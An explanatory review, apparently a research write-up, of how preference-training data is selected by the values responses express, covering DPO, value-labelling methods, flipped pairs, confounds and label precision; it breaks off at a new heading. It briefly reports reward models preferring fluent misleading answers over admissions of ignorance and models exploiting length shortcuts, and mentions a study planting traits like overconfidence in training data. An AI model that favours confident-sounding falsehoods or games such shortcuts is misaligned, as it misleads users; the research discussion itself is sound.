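# Selecting preference data by the values that responses express, and the confounds this introduces

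## What are preference data, and what does it mean for a response to express a value?

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, and much of this later training uses preference data. These data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, with the preferred one called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. One response may be more honest, more empathetic or funnier than the other, so a pair can teach a model to express particular values as well as to give good answers in general. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the values that each response expresses, selected the pairs in which only one response expressed a given value, and trained models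 to favour that response. However, honest responses, for example, may also differ from the responses they are paired with in other ways, and a model can learn those differences instead.

### A preference pair and its annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the example pairs that its annotators saw. In one, the prompt is "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Both responses are three sentences long. Response 1 says that sources such as solar and wind help limit climate change in many ways; that renewables draw on resources that nature replenishes, whereas fossil fuels run out; and that switching to renewables will greatly benefit public health and the environment, since extracting and burning fossil fuels pollutes air and water. Response 2 says that solar, wind and hydro power have many benefits; that their energy is clean, which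 lowers greenhouse gas emissions and dependence on fossil fuels; and that they are sustainable, which protects the environment and saves resources for later generations.

The guidelines rate Response 1 as better because it adds something about the transition to renewables and its effect on the environment. But it is also longer, at 50 words to 43, and only Response 1 mentions public health, while only Response 2 mentions hydro power. The standard training methods use only the rating, not the reason for it.

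Either people or a model can supply the mark. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs. The scale ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no ties. They averaged the three closest judgements and dropped the pairs on which annotators stayed divided. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw judgements to 0.878 after this cleaning, on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so much of the final consistency comes from discarding the doubtful cases. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which did not filter crowdworkers by agreement, reports that workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

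Annotators' instructions also affect which responses they prefer, so a model trained on those preferences is trained on the instructions' priorities. HelpSteer2-Preference required annotators to rank responses by how well they followed the prompt, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and to choose the shorter response if all else was equal.

### How a model learns from pairs

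The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and y₁ ≻ y₂ means that the annotator prefers y₁. The reward r(x, y) measures how good y is as an answer to x. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and a 95% chance if it is three points.

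Nobody observes r directly, so developers estimate it. A reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a score. Write y⁺ for the response that training rewards and y⁻ for the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need a separate reward model. Arora and colleagues used DPO.

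The derivation is short. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the language model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the same model before this training. Let β be a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For any reward r, the best possible model under that penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

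where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses, and it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a pair:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

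If the model starts identical to the reference, both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

These formulas use the difference between two scores and contain no term for honesty, helpfulness or any other quality. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Similarly, a model's log-probability for a response is a sum over its successive words, so if two responses open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel and the model learns nothing about it from the pair. The model learns from the places where the responses differ, and it can lower its loss by favoring any feature that is more common in the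 preferred responses, whether or not an annotator cared about it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names response length and style as shortcuts that models exploit in this way, with or without a separate reward model.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of responses that researchers had written by hand. One prompt asks how the US presidential election works. The better response is "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The worse one is a fluent explanation that opens with a claim to have searched the web, names a government site as its source, and puts the total number of electors at 270. (The total is 538, and a candidate needs 270 for a majority.) The reward models strongly preferred the worse response. Bai and colleagues suspect this was partly because the reward models had trained only on responses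 written by models, so the human-written text was unfamiliar. But in each of their three most confident errors on this test, the reward models preferred a thorough-sounding answer with misleading content to an admission of ignorance.

### Four datasets

Arora and colleagues pooled four public datasets, none of which had selection by value as its purpose.

HH-RLHF is a dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest response, and in a separate task meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one.

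*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety research dataset of the same name, for which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with suggestions from OpenAI's model GPT-4. The two judgements can conflict. In one pair, both responses explain how to steal classified files from a government database, and the annotators marked the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful.

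Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to provide feedback that was cheaper to collect at scale than human judgement. They had GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common way to turn these scores into preference pairs is to take the response with the highest average score as chosen and draw one of the other three at random as rejected.

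*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) is an NVIDIA dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 people in the United States rated its responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity has its own rating partly because a reward model trained only on which response won may learn to reward length rather than quality.

These labels don't include empathy, humor or curiosity, and only UltraFeedback scores honesty separately. Anyone who wants to select data by such traits must first decide what counts as a value and then add the labels.

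### Two meanings of "value"

Psychologists attribute values to people, who are supposed to hold them from one situation to the next. The best-known scheme, by Shalom Schwartz, originally had ten basic values, including self-direction and universalism. Researchers measure these values with surveys in which respondents rate how much they agree with statements about, for instance, enjoying life's pleasures, and the resulting score describes the respondent.

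*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. Huang and colleagues judge this from the response and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. When a user complains that a job does not fit, a response that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", and one that suggests using the time to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". The researchers had a Claude model list the values expressed in 308,210 conversations, which produced a list of 3,307.

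The two approaches differ mainly in what they label, a person in one case and a piece of text in the other. Their vocabularies for human values are similar. Huang and colleagues found a rough equivalent in their catalogue for every value on Schwartz's list, although the catalogue also has many entries, such as "logical coherence", that schemes made for people seldom include.

This matters for selecting training data because an annotator can record that one response to a prompt expresses empathy and another does not, whereas a survey score does not attach to a single response. Arora and colleagues add that Schwartz's scheme presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and that its values are hard to interpret and express in a conversation. They therefore define values as behavioural traits that can show in generated text. Their objection is practical and not decisive, since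 they also cite Choi and colleagues (2025), who used supervised fine-tuning to train models towards Schwartz's values, such as benevolence and achievement.

The text-based definition has a drawback, which is clearest for honesty. The instructions that Arora and colleagues gave to human annotators illustrate honesty as text that mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. A reader can see such a remark in the response, but judging whether the rest of the response is true often takes outside knowledge. The false answer about the election names its source, so an annotator looking for visible traits might well label it as transparent. Such a label also doesn't establish why the trait is there, or whether the same model would show it when the user pushes back. Some values appear mainly in what a response omits. Discretion, for example, may consist in not mentioning something, which leaves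 little to label.

### Confounds

A confound is a feature that differs along with the one of interest, so that either could account for the effect. For example, if someone sleeps better after buying a new mattress and giving up afternoon coffee in the same week, they can't tell from that week alone whether the mattress, the lack of coffee, or both helped.

Honest answers offer a natural example in preference data. Asked whether a used car with 150,000 kilometres on it is a safe buy, a careless response says yes. An honest one says that mileage alone cannot settle the matter, and lists what the buyer should check. It is longer because the admission and the conditions take up words. Now imagine a set of pairs in which the rewarded response is always the honest one and always 100 words longer. Let the reward be

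r = a·h + b·l

where h is 1 for an honest response and 0 otherwise, l is length in hundreds of words, and a and b are the weights that training has to find. The gap in every pair is a + b. A model that cares only about honesty (a = 2, b = 0) predicts the marks with 88% confidence, and so does a model that cares only about length (a = 0, b = 2). Their losses are identical. They part ways on a pair like the one about the election, where the honest response is the short one: the first model favours it by two points and the second rejects it by two.

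Real pairs are rarely so uniform. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, reports that chosen responses in the dataset's helpfulness part average 84.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 76.5, so the shorter response may still have won in many pairs. With a partial link like this, a model can learn some of each feature, and the training loss can't be used to tell how much of each it learned. A larger dataset doesn't help by itself. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out as pairs are added, but a confound pushes the model in the same direction throughout, so the model learns it more firmly from more pairs of the same type.

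## How are preference pairs sorted into value-specific subsets?

Arora and colleagues combined their four datasets and drew fifteen training sets, one for each value they wanted models to express. If only the rejected response in a pair expressed the value, they swapped the two responses so that training always rewarded the one that expressed it. Because this procedure uses only one difference between the responses and leaves all others in place, its details affect which confounds end up in a subset.

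### Listing the values in each response

The labelling model was Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, an open-weight model. The prompt came from Huang and colleagues, who had used it with Claude. It instructs the model to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them, promotes values through its own choices and framing, adds considerations the user didn't mention, or reframes or redirects requests. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning, then names each value in one to four words or writes "none".

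These instructions are broad. Suppose a user wants help with a petition against an unjust parking fine. Drafting the petition helps the user achieve fairness, so the model could reasonably list "fairness" for a response that does so, although the label then reflects the topic more than the manner of the answer. Both responses should get the label if both draft the petition, but if one refuses, the label separates a helpful response from a refusal.

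The model can also use any words to label values. Arora and colleagues report "empathy", "understanding" and "compassion" as separate values. A response labeled "compassion" therefore counts as lacking empathy unless someone merges synonyms first, and they describe no such step. Some pairs may enter the empathy subset only because the model described two similar responses in different words.

The model reads each response without seeing the other response in the pair. It records whether a value is present but not how strongly it is expressed, so a response with one sympathetic sentence and a response that is sympathetic throughout can both get the same label, "empathy".

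### Choosing the fifteen values

Arora and colleagues set three criteria for a value. It had to have at least 500 samples in the pooled data and belong to the Social, Protective or Personal category in the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues. It also had to occur in only one response of a pair, which is a condition on pairs (the exactly-one rule discussed below).

Huang and colleagues built that taxonomy by grouping similar values in their catalogue, first into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. The two top-level categories that Arora and colleagues left out, Practical and Epistemic, account for more than half of all the value expressions that Huang and colleagues counted. Responses can still express these values when they are not targets. An honest response may also be the more logically coherent one, so a model can learn coherence along with honesty.

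The researchers chose fifteen of the values that met the criteria by hand: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humor, justice, discretion, deception and violence. They wanted a mix of positive, neutral and negative values, and included the negative ones to study trade-offs with safety training. The fifteen are therefore not a representative sample of the values in the datasets.

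### The exactly-one rule

Write D for the pooled data. Each entry is a triple (x, yᶜ, yʳ) of a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Let V(x, y) be the set of values that the labelling model lists for response y to prompt x. The subset for a value v is then

S(v) = { (x, yᶜ, yʳ) ∈ D : v ∈ V(x, yᶜ) ⊕ v ∈ V(x, yʳ) }

The symbol ∈ means "is in", the colon means "such that", and ⊕ is the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two statements beside it is true. So S(v) contains every pair in which v is on the list for either the chosen response or the rejected response, but not both.

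The formula selects pairs without yet saying which response to reward. For that, set

y⁺ = yᶜ if v ∈ V(x, yᶜ), and y⁺ = yʳ if v ∈ V(x, yʳ)

and let y⁻ be the other response. These are the y⁺ and y⁻ that go into the DPO loss. In a flipped pair, y⁺ is the response that the annotator rejected, and training raises its probability relative to the one the annotator preferred.

In this invented example, the target value is empathy, and a user who has failed a driving test for the third time asks what to do next. The four response pairs below show how this rule differs from simpler ones.

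- Pair A: the chosen response acknowledges the disappointment and suggests lessons with a new instructor. The rejected one only suggests the lessons.
- Pair B: the chosen response is a useful list of common faults with an exercise for each. The rejected one sympathises at length and adds a vague tip.
- Pair C: both responses sympathise, and the chosen one gives better advice.
- Pair D: neither sympathises, and only the chosen one gets the waiting period before a new test right.

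| Pair | Empathy in chosen | Empathy in rejected | Rule: chosen expresses the value | Rule: exactly one, unflipped pairs only | Rule: exactly one, with flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | keep | keep | keep |
| B | no | yes | drop | drop | keep, flipped |
| C | yes | yes | keep | drop | drop |
| D | no | no | drop | drop | drop |

A rule based only on whether the chosen response expresses the value keeps pair C, where both responses sympathise. The loss depends on how the two responses differ, so training on this pair mainly improves the model's advice. A subset with many such pairs would seem empathetic to someone reading the chosen responses, but would do little to make a model more empathetic.

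Keeping only unflipped pairs that meet the exactly-one rule avoids this problem, but then every rewarded response is both the empathetic one and the one the annotator preferred. Annotators tend to prefer correct and clear answers, so the model may learn those qualities along with empathy, or instead of it. Keeping only these pairs would also shrink the data by more than half, leaving 230 pairs for violence, fewer than the 500 that Arora and colleagues required.

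Flipping keeps more data and weakens the link between the value and the annotators' general preferences. The drawback is that training on pair B now rewards a vague tip over a useful list.

### How much of the data is flipped

Arora and colleagues report, for each value, how many pairs have the value in the chosen response and how many have it in the rejected one. Added up over the fifteen subsets, the counts are 101,858 and 110,226. The subsets thus have 212,084 entries, and 52% of them are flipped. (These are entries and not distinct pairs, since one pair can be in several subsets. If one response is honest and the other empathetic, the pair belongs to both the honesty and the empathy subset, and the two subsets reward opposite responses.)

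The flipped share for empathy is 53% (35,352 of 66,509). For thirteen of the fifteen values, the share is between 48% (legality) and 55% (discretion). It is higher for deception (62%) and violence (64%), as expected if annotators tend to reject deceptive and violent responses.

The subsets therefore largely relabel the annotators' choices, and the annotators' marks play no direct part in the final training sets. Even if all four datasets had no such marks, a pair with one honest response would still enter the honesty subset, with the honest response rewarded, and the same holds for every other value. The marks matter only indirectly, by affecting how the datasets were built. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4's scores usually influence which two responses are paired. Otherwise the datasets supply paired texts, and the labelling model's output determines which text is treated as better.

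Arora and colleagues found that their models kept nearly the same scores on question-answering benchmarks, and suggest that this is because the original datasets were built to improve such skills. The texts in those datasets may well help, but the annotators' judgements of which answer was better can't be the reason, because flipping removes them.

The share of flipped pairs also shows how closely the original preferences are related to these values. Annotators chose the empathetic response in 47% of pairs, slightly less than half. If they had strongly favoured empathy, few pairs would have needed flipping. The deviation from half is small but too large to be chance in a sample of this size, so annotators slightly disfavoured either empathy or something that tends to come with it.

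The shares may be so close to half for several reasons. Most of the annotators were judging helpfulness or harm, and nobody asked them about humor or curiosity. Preferences may also point in opposite directions in different datasets and cancel out in the total. Labeling errors also pull the share towards 50%. If annotators preferred the response with the value in 60% of pairs, but the label was on the wrong response in a fifth of them, the observed share would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The counts alone can't show how much each factor contributes.

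Human choices are more informative about principles that are closer to what the annotators had to judge. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF under 21 principles about being helpful and avoiding harm. Among pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, the human choice went against the principles in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, well below the 50% expected by chance. The comparison with the fifteen values isn't exact, because Buyl and colleagues set aside the pairs on which principles conflicted, and GPT-4o saw both responses at once. But it suggests that the weak link between preference and value is specific to these fifteen values, as Mistral labelled them, rather than a general property of preference data.

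### Comparing the two responses directly

Buyl and colleagues' approach can also be used to build training sets. For each principle, the judging model is given the prompt and both responses, and picks the response that better follows the principle, or neither. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, applied the same judging prompt to the four datasets that Arora and colleagues used and two more. As values, they used 66 behaviours from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as acknowledging uncertainty or giving honest feedback on creative work.

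Liu and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, gives to its three possible answers: A, B and NA (no preference). A pair counts as relevant to a value if

|p(A) − p(B)| ≥ 0.5

With probabilities of 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for NA, the difference between A and B is 0.65 and the pair qualifies. With 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the difference is 0.30 and the pair doesn't qualify, even though A is still the most likely answer. Because the rule uses the absolute value of the difference, whether a pair qualifies doesn't depend on which response the annotators chose, as with the exactly-one rule.

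The two methods treat pair C from the driving test differently. Both responses sympathise, so the exactly-one rule drops the pair. A judge that sees them side by side may find one much warmer, which makes the pair usable. Synonyms are also less of a problem for the judge, because it is given a definition of the value and doesn't have to come up with the word. But side-by-side judging takes more computation. Liu and colleagues judged 334,610 pairs for each of 66 values, or about 22 million comparisons. Open-ended listing takes two readings per pair, however many values a researcher later studies.

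Liu and colleagues found that 82% of the pairs they judged were relevant to at least one value, and many to several. They assigned each pair to at most one value, using an optimisation method that favours the values with the largest probability difference and caps every value at 4,000 pairs. They also kept only one pair per prompt to avoid conflicting signals about the same question. This produced 49 subsets of 4,000 pairs each; the other 17 values had too few suitable pairs.

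When the subsets are the same size and share no pairs, a difference between two trained models can't be due to the amount of data or to shared examples. But the rewarded response in a pair assigned to honesty may still be the more empathetic one, because assigning a pair to a subset doesn't change its text. In some cases, the value and the confound can't be separated even in principle. For example, one of the 66 behaviours is avoiding unnecessary padding, so a subset for it should favour shorter responses.

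### Labels that come with the dataset, and trained classifiers

Some datasets already separate preferences by value. A researcher who wants to train for harmlessness can use the part of HH-RLHF in which crowdworkers judged harm. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, so the same pairs can train a model towards either one. Where the two labels disagree, the two training sets reward opposite responses.

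Annotators judged the quality in question for such splits, so nobody has to infer it afterwards or flip anything. But the splits cover only the qualities that the dataset's designers thought of, and the marks are imperfect. When Buyl and colleagues repeated their test with the two kinds of mark in PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety marks contradicted the agreed principles in 14.0% of cases and the helpfulness marks in 20.0%. Some of these contradictions may be mistakes by GPT-4o, which served as the standard.

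Another option is to train a classifier on hand-labelled examples. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had five researchers label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF with one of seven values, including "Wisdom/Knowledge", "Information Seeking" and "Empathy & Helpfulness". They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier takes little compute to run, and its fixed list of labels rules out the problem with synonyms.

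Obi and colleagues wanted to audit datasets, not build training sets. The classifier gives each response only one label, which is a serious drawback for sorting pairs. For example, a response might comfort someone whose father has died and also explain how to register the death. If the classifier labels it "Information Seeking", a rule based on these labels will treat the response as lacking empathy.

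Their results also offer weak evidence that annotators' choices reveal little about values. The classifier assigned "Wisdom/Knowledge" to 33.84% of the chosen texts in HH-RLHF and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and the category for justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. But the classifier would often give both texts in a pair the same label even if the responses differed a great deal. Each text includes the user's messages, which are the same for both responses, and labels such as "Information Seeking" describe what the user wants at least as much as how the assistant answers. The classifier also reads at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may not reach the final response.

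### Scores from embeddings and internal activations

The remaining methods don't produce labels in words. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A researcher could embed a definition of honesty and both responses, and reward the response that lies closer to the definition. Alternatively, one can use a language model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes a text. Liu and colleagues built what are known as persona vectors from these. They took responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction u that stands for the value. A pair could then get the score

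s = u · [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)]

where h(x, y) is the average activation over response y, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive score means that y₁ lies further in the direction of the value, and a large one means that the responses differ a lot. One could keep the pairs with the largest scores in either direction and reward the response on the higher side.

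Liu and colleagues used the vectors to predict how training a model on one value would change its behaviour on others, not to sort pairs. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for embeddings of the values' written descriptions. This suggests, though only indirectly, that closeness to a definition would be a poor way to choose training pairs.

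*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to select data, mostly to keep a model from learning unwanted concepts. The method first estimates what a model would learn from a preference dataset. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts, and statistical tests identify the features that differ most between preferred and dispreferred responses. If one of these features is unwanted, a developer can remove or down-weight the data in which it explains the preference. The same scores could be used to select pairs that favour a wanted concept.

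Preference data can be selected by whole pair, by passage or by single token. Bhalla and colleagues tested their methods by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of a Llama model's training data and then trying to keep the model from learning them. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits that are spread across a response. Empathy and honesty are probably such traits, which is a reason to score whole responses.

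Unlike yes-or-no labels, scores show degree. But a direction built from contrasting examples includes every consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If the honest examples are longer than the dishonest ones, or contain more refusals, the direction for honesty partly measures length or refusal, and the highest-scoring pairs will also be those that differ most in length or refusal.

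## How reliable are the value labels?

Arora and colleagues flipped preference pairs to match their value labels, so any errors in the labels carry over into the training data. Some values have many more labeling errors than others.

### The human check

From each of the fifteen subsets, Arora and colleagues drew 100 responses that Mistral had labelled with the subset's value. Three people read each response alongside a list of four values, the target and three distractors. They could tick any number of values or none, and gave a short reason for each tick. A label counted as correct if at least one of the three ticked the target value. Precision, the share of correct labels, averaged 76.67% over the fifteen values.

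| Value | Precision (%) | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 99 | 0.67 |
| Deception | 97 | 0.54 |
| Legality | 94 | 0.55 |
| Honesty | 84 | 0.46 |
| Engagement | 83 | 0.48 |
| Personalization | 82 | 0.45 |
| Humor | 80 | 0.48 |
| Justice | 79 | 0.47 |
| Open-mindedness | 78 | 0.45 |
| Privacy | 77 | 0.43 |
| Creativity | 73 | 0.52 |
| Fairness | 69 | 0.47 |
| Discretion | 63 | 0.37 |
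| Curiosity | 54 | 0.52 |
| Empathy | 38 | 0.53 |

The agreement column gives the mean Jaccard index. For two annotators, the index is the number of values both ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. If one ticks honesty and privacy and the other ticks only honesty, the index is 0.5.

The average of 76.67% gives every value equal weight. Empathy has the lowest precision and by far the largest subset, so weighting each value by its number of pairs lowers the average to about 64%.

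Requiring only one tick out of three is also a lenient standard. If three annotators each ticked one of the four boxes at random, at least one would tick the target in 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of cases. This isn't a true chance level, since annotators could leave every box empty, but curiosity and empathy both fall below 58%.

Arora and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, counting a value only if all three annotators ticked it. No value met this standard in 46% of the examples. The researchers excluded those examples and found a precision of 77.24% on the rest. This figure is similar to the earlier one but covers only examples where all three annotators agreed on at least one value. If the excluded examples count as failures, all three annotators confirmed the target value in about 42% of the sample (0.54 × 0.7724).

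### The check with larger models

Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, repeated the check on the full subsets, choosing from a list of sixteen values. Llama confirmed the target value in 80.95% of cases and Mistral-Small in 71.69%. A random guess of one value would be right 5.89% of the time, and a random set of five would include the target 29.30% of the time. The second baseline is fairer because the models listed about five values per response (5.3 for Llama and 4.7 for Mistral-Small).

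Both models did far better than chance, but the chance baseline assumes guesses spread evenly over the sixteen values, and a model may list some values more often than others. A model that lists empathy for 80% of all responses, regardless of content, would confirm about 80% of the empathy subset even if that subset were a random sample. A more informative baseline would be how often the model lists a value for responses outside that value's subset, but Arora and colleagues do not report this.

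The checking prompt also repeats most of the labelling prompt's broad instructions. If these led Mistral to label the topic of a response rather than its manner, they could have the same effect on the larger models. The prompt's example answer is "empathy, personalization", which may have made the models more likely to list those two values.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of labelled responses that express the value. Recall is the share of responses expressing the value that get the label. If 200 of 1,000 responses express empathy, and a model applies the empathy label to 150 responses, 120 of them correctly, its precision is 120/150 = 80% and its recall is 120/200 = 60%.

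A model's precision and recall for a value can differ widely. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had models name the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. When the models answered "universalism", they were right 83% of the time, but they found only 48% of the universalism texts.

Arora and colleagues measured only precision because they sampled responses that already had the label. Measuring recall would mean reading responses without the label to find values the labelling model missed. This takes a lot of reading for rare values. If one response in 500 expresses violence, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 20 examples.

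Low recall matters for the exactly-one rule, which depends on the label being absent from one response as much as on its being present in the other. Suppose both responses in a pair express empathy, and the labelling model detects empathy with probability R, independently for each response. The rule should drop this pair, but it keeps the pair whenever the model detects empathy in one response and misses it in the other. The probability of that is

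2R(1 − R)

With a recall of 80%, the rule selects 32% of the pairs it should exclude. The human check can't detect these errors because the rewarded response does express empathy and so counts as a success. But these pairs contain little or no contrast in empathy for a model to learn from.

### Values that people expect of every assistant

Arora and colleagues say precision is low for empathy because it is a "default" value that most language models express most of the time. People may not tick empathy for a polite "I'm sorry to hear that" because they expect it of any assistant and only notice empathy that goes further. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty checking their own labels. Their reviewers struggled to distinguish ordinary helpfulness from responses that went "above and beyond", and the researchers decided to keep such baseline values in their catalogue.

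The agreement figures are consistent with this explanation. The annotators agreed with one another more on the empathy examples (0.53) than on most other values, so they don't seem to have been unusually confused. They may have shared a higher threshold than Mistral's. But the index covers all four options, so some of this agreement may be about the distractors.

But if nearly every response expresses some empathy, the response Mistral did not label probably does too, and the exactly-one rule should have dropped the pair. Many pairs would then be in the subset only because Mistral happened to list a common trait for just one of the two responses. The labelled response may still be the more empathetic one, but the check did not compare them.

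Violence and deception are at the other extreme, easy to notice because people don't expect them from an assistant. Even for these labels, it can be unclear what a correct label means. Huang and colleagues' reviewers debated whether an assistant that writes a prayer at a user's request expresses religious devotion, and a violent story written on request raises the same question. The 99% for violence shows that people saw violence in the text, but that violence could come from the user's request as much as from the assistant's manner.

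Curiosity has a different problem. Annotators often confused it with engagement, since a follow-up question can be a sign of either.

### What 38% precision would mean for the empathy subset

The empathy subset has 66,509 pairs. At 38% precision, the rewarded response expresses empathy in about 25,300 of them and doesn't in the other 41,200. This assumes that the 100 sampled responses are representative of the subset, and that a response expresses empathy only if at least one of three annotators ticked empathy. With sampling error alone, the 25,300 figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 32,000. If the annotators set too high a threshold because of the default-value problem, it could be much larger, for example about 53,200 at 80% precision.

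Even an exact figure for precision would not show how strongly the subset favours empathy, because that also depends on the other response. Let N be the number of pairs, p the share of rewarded responses that express empathy, and u the share of the other responses that do. Pairs in which both or neither express it cancel out, which leaves

N(p − u) = (pairs where only the rewarded response expresses empathy) − (pairs where only the other one does)

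If p is 0.38 and u is 0.10, the pairs that favour empathy outnumber those that penalise it by about 18,600. If u is also 0.38, the difference is zero and the subset doesn't favour empathy. Nobody has measured u for these subsets.

The mislabelled pairs still affect training, because the model learns from whatever else differs between the responses, including anything that made Mistral list empathy by mistake. If the same feature often causes this mistake, it becomes a confound.

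Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors, but argue that the subsets only need to be good enough to induce the target value. As evidence, they cite the values their trained models express, although they used the same labelling model to identify those values.

### Whether label errors are random

Chetvergov and colleagues' results suggest that when models mislabel a text, they often choose a value similar to the correct one. Across the 20 models with reliable output, the first answer was correct for 68.3% of texts, and the correct value was among the top three answers for 89.2%. Schwartz's scheme arranges values in a circle, with similar ones next to each other. In about 51% of errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one, compared with 24% if each model's wrong answers had been shuffled at random.

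Many of the errors also went mainly in one direction. The models mistook universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) for benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) in 29.5% of cases, but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9%. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A benevolence subset selected with such a model's labels would contain many responses about fairness to everyone. Text length had no measurable effect on accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, though all the texts were short.

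The errors also depend on the labelling method. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic value-scoring methods to the same free-form answers from language models. One method found a value in 53% of the answers, and the other four in 96% or 97%. Two methods picked the same top value as a reference classifier in only about 32% of answers. A different labelling model could therefore produce a substantially different subset from the same data.

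### Why other studies report higher figures

Huang and colleagues, whose labelling prompt Arora and colleagues reused, report that its output matched human judgement in 98.8% of cases. They tested it on 80 conversations, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the smaller Mistral model. Their reviewers also had an easier task, which was to think of the values they would have named, then check whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning made sense. People will tend to accept more answers when they only have to judge whether an answer is reasonable than when they must pick the value from a list with distractors. Unlike the check by Arora and colleagues, this one looked for missing values, but the researchers did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

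Obi and colleagues report high figures for a different task. Their five annotators reached an agreement of 0.85 on 200 texts from HH-RLHF, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These annotators had discussed the categories over several rounds beforehand, whereas Arora and colleagues gave theirs brief instructions and told them to use their own judgement. Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier that was about 80% accurate, and people judged 84% of 500 sampled outputs to be correct.

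These figures measure how well the classifier uses the first 128 tokens of a text to identify the one value that best describes it. They don't show how accurately it judges whether a response expresses empathy, or whether its labels can distinguish between two responses to the same prompt.

### How much people agree

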